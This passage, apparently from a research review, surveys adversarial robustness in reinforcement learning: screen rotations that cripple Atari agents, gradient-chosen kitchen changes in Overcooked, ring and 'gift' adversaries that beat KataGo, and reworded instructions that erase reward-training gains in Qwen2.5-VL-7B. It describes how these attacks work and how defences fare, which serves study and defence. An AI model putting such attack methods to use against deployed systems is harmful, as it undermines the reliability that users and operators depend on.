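*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests changes to Atari screens that require no knowledge of the agent: brightness, blur, compression artefacts, small rotations, shifts and changes of perspective. In BankHeist, rotating the screen by 1.4 degrees lowered the average score to 2, compared with 15 under a Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper's main claim is that adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) also concludes that certified adversarial training limits how well agents generalise.

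Shifting a screen by one pixel moves every sharp edge, which changes some values far more than a limit of 1/255 allows. This explains why robust training could fail to protect against such a shift, but not why it would do harm. Korkmaz set the strength of each change separately for each game, with rotations from 1.4 to 5 degrees, so the damage in one game is weak evidence of how a fixed rotation would affect another.

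Other researchers' results are mixed and bear on the claim only indirectly. Sun and colleagues tested DP-DQN, another defence that cleans up images with a diffusion model, on two of Korkmaz's changes in Freeway. It scored 27.2 after a one-degree rotation and 26.8 after a one-pixel shift, compared with 29.0 under PGD at 15/255. They didn't report an ordinary agent's scores under the same two changes, which are needed to test Korkmaz's claim. Their SHIFT results fit the claim in AirSim and contradict it in Freeway.

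An experiment with changed environments gives some evidence against a general version of it. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Before play starts, the attacker makes up to three small changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on a counter. Each of these could also happen in normal play. The attack uses gradients to estimate which changes would most disturb the agent's usual actions. These are average scores over six kitchens:

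| Training | Unchanged kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, trained for longer | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL, budget 1/255 | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL, which trains against bounded noise, beat the ordinary agent in five of the six kitchens under deliberately chosen changes. Its protection carried over, but the benefit was slight, and the training lowered its normal score by a third. Varying the starting kitchen worked about three times as well.

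An agent that fails completely in a changed kitchen earns no reward, so reinforcement learning has nothing to build on. Wang and Liu's own method, BAT, therefore starts with supervised learning, which teaches the agent to act in changed kitchens roughly as it did in the original one. Reinforcement learning then continues on a mixture of kitchens. The normal score also rose, so there was no trade-off here between robustness and normal performance.

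### New opponents in Go

In Go, an attacker can only play legal moves. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but an earlier adversary beat a 2022 version in 97% of games by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already built the first by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions, 0.08% in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary.

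For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary until it stopped improving. They then trained a new adversary against the updated KataGo. They attacked both defences with adversaries that could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights or gradients. A "visit" is one step of KataGo's search before a move, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

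| Defended program | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The gift attack exploits a new weakness. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other adversaries all use rings, which differ mainly in their size and the stones inside them. People find these variants no harder to handle, but KataGo seems to have learned the danger of particular rings rather than of rings in general.

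The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat it too. Tseng and colleagues suspect the vulnerability comes from self-play, in which the program trains only against opponents that play as it does.

After nine rounds of training, the program beat all the earlier adversaries in the series, and raising its search from 256 to 1,024 visits meant that attacking it took about four times as much computation. But the separately trained adversary still used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

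### Reworded instructions and altered images

Reward training can also create a weakness that the original model didn't have. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, with rewards for correct answers. The standard reward is 1 if the answer is right and in the requested format, and 0 otherwise, so it can't distinguish a wrong answer from a badly formatted one. These are accuracies averaged over seven sets of questions:

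| Training | Usual instruction | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Standard reward training | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| The same with five instruction templates | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| PIRL | 52.8% | 52.7% |

Standard training gained 2.3 points with the usual instruction, but the whole gain disappeared when the instruction was reworded. Tang and colleagues' method, PIRL, preserved the gain under rewording. PIRL uses the five templates and gives separate rewards for a correct answer (+1), a wrong answer in the right format (0) and a format failure (−1). It also perturbs the instruction's embeddings, much as continuous adversarial training does, and penalises the model if its answer probabilities change.

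The improvement may come from the templates and the new reward rather than the perturbations. On three sets of exam questions, rewording lowered accuracy by 2.3 points after standard training. After training with the templates and the new reward, the change was 0.0 points, and with the perturbations added it was +0.6. Tang and colleagues treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive, which includes the 0.6-point difference from adding the perturbations.

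The protection is also narrow. Training with only the instructions perturbed protected the model against rewording but not against altered images. Protecting against those required training on perturbed images. Training on both gave slightly better protection against rewording than training on perturbed instructions alone. When the layout of scanned documents changed at test time, PIRL lost 20.5 points and standard training lost 22.8.

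### Why some protection carries over

Robustness carries over in many of these cases because the new attack overlaps with the one used in training. FGSM searches the same set of perturbed inputs as PGD, many small Euclidean changes fit within an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and a new wording of an instruction resembles the five used in training.

Two attackers can have the same options and use them very differently. Every Go adversary plays legal moves, and AT-DPT's fixed and adaptive attackers both falsify rewards. Robustness to other attacks seems to depend on how much of the attacker's range the training search covers. For images, the many random starts that Mądry and colleagues tried suggest that a single PGD run adequately represents the full range of allowed perturbations. A Go adversary has far more possible strategies, and nine rounds of training sampled only a few.

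Some defenses gave some protection against attacks that had little overlap with the one used in training, as ALR did against StAdv and RADIAL did in the changed kitchens. ALR makes the network's output less sensitive in general, which plausibly helps against changes not seen in training. It only partly replaces training on the new attack. ALR alone gave 48.2% under StAdv, and adding fine-tuning on StAdv raised this to 61.5%.

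Carry-over also requires that the original robustness be real, unlike the reward-trained classifier's resistance to PGD.
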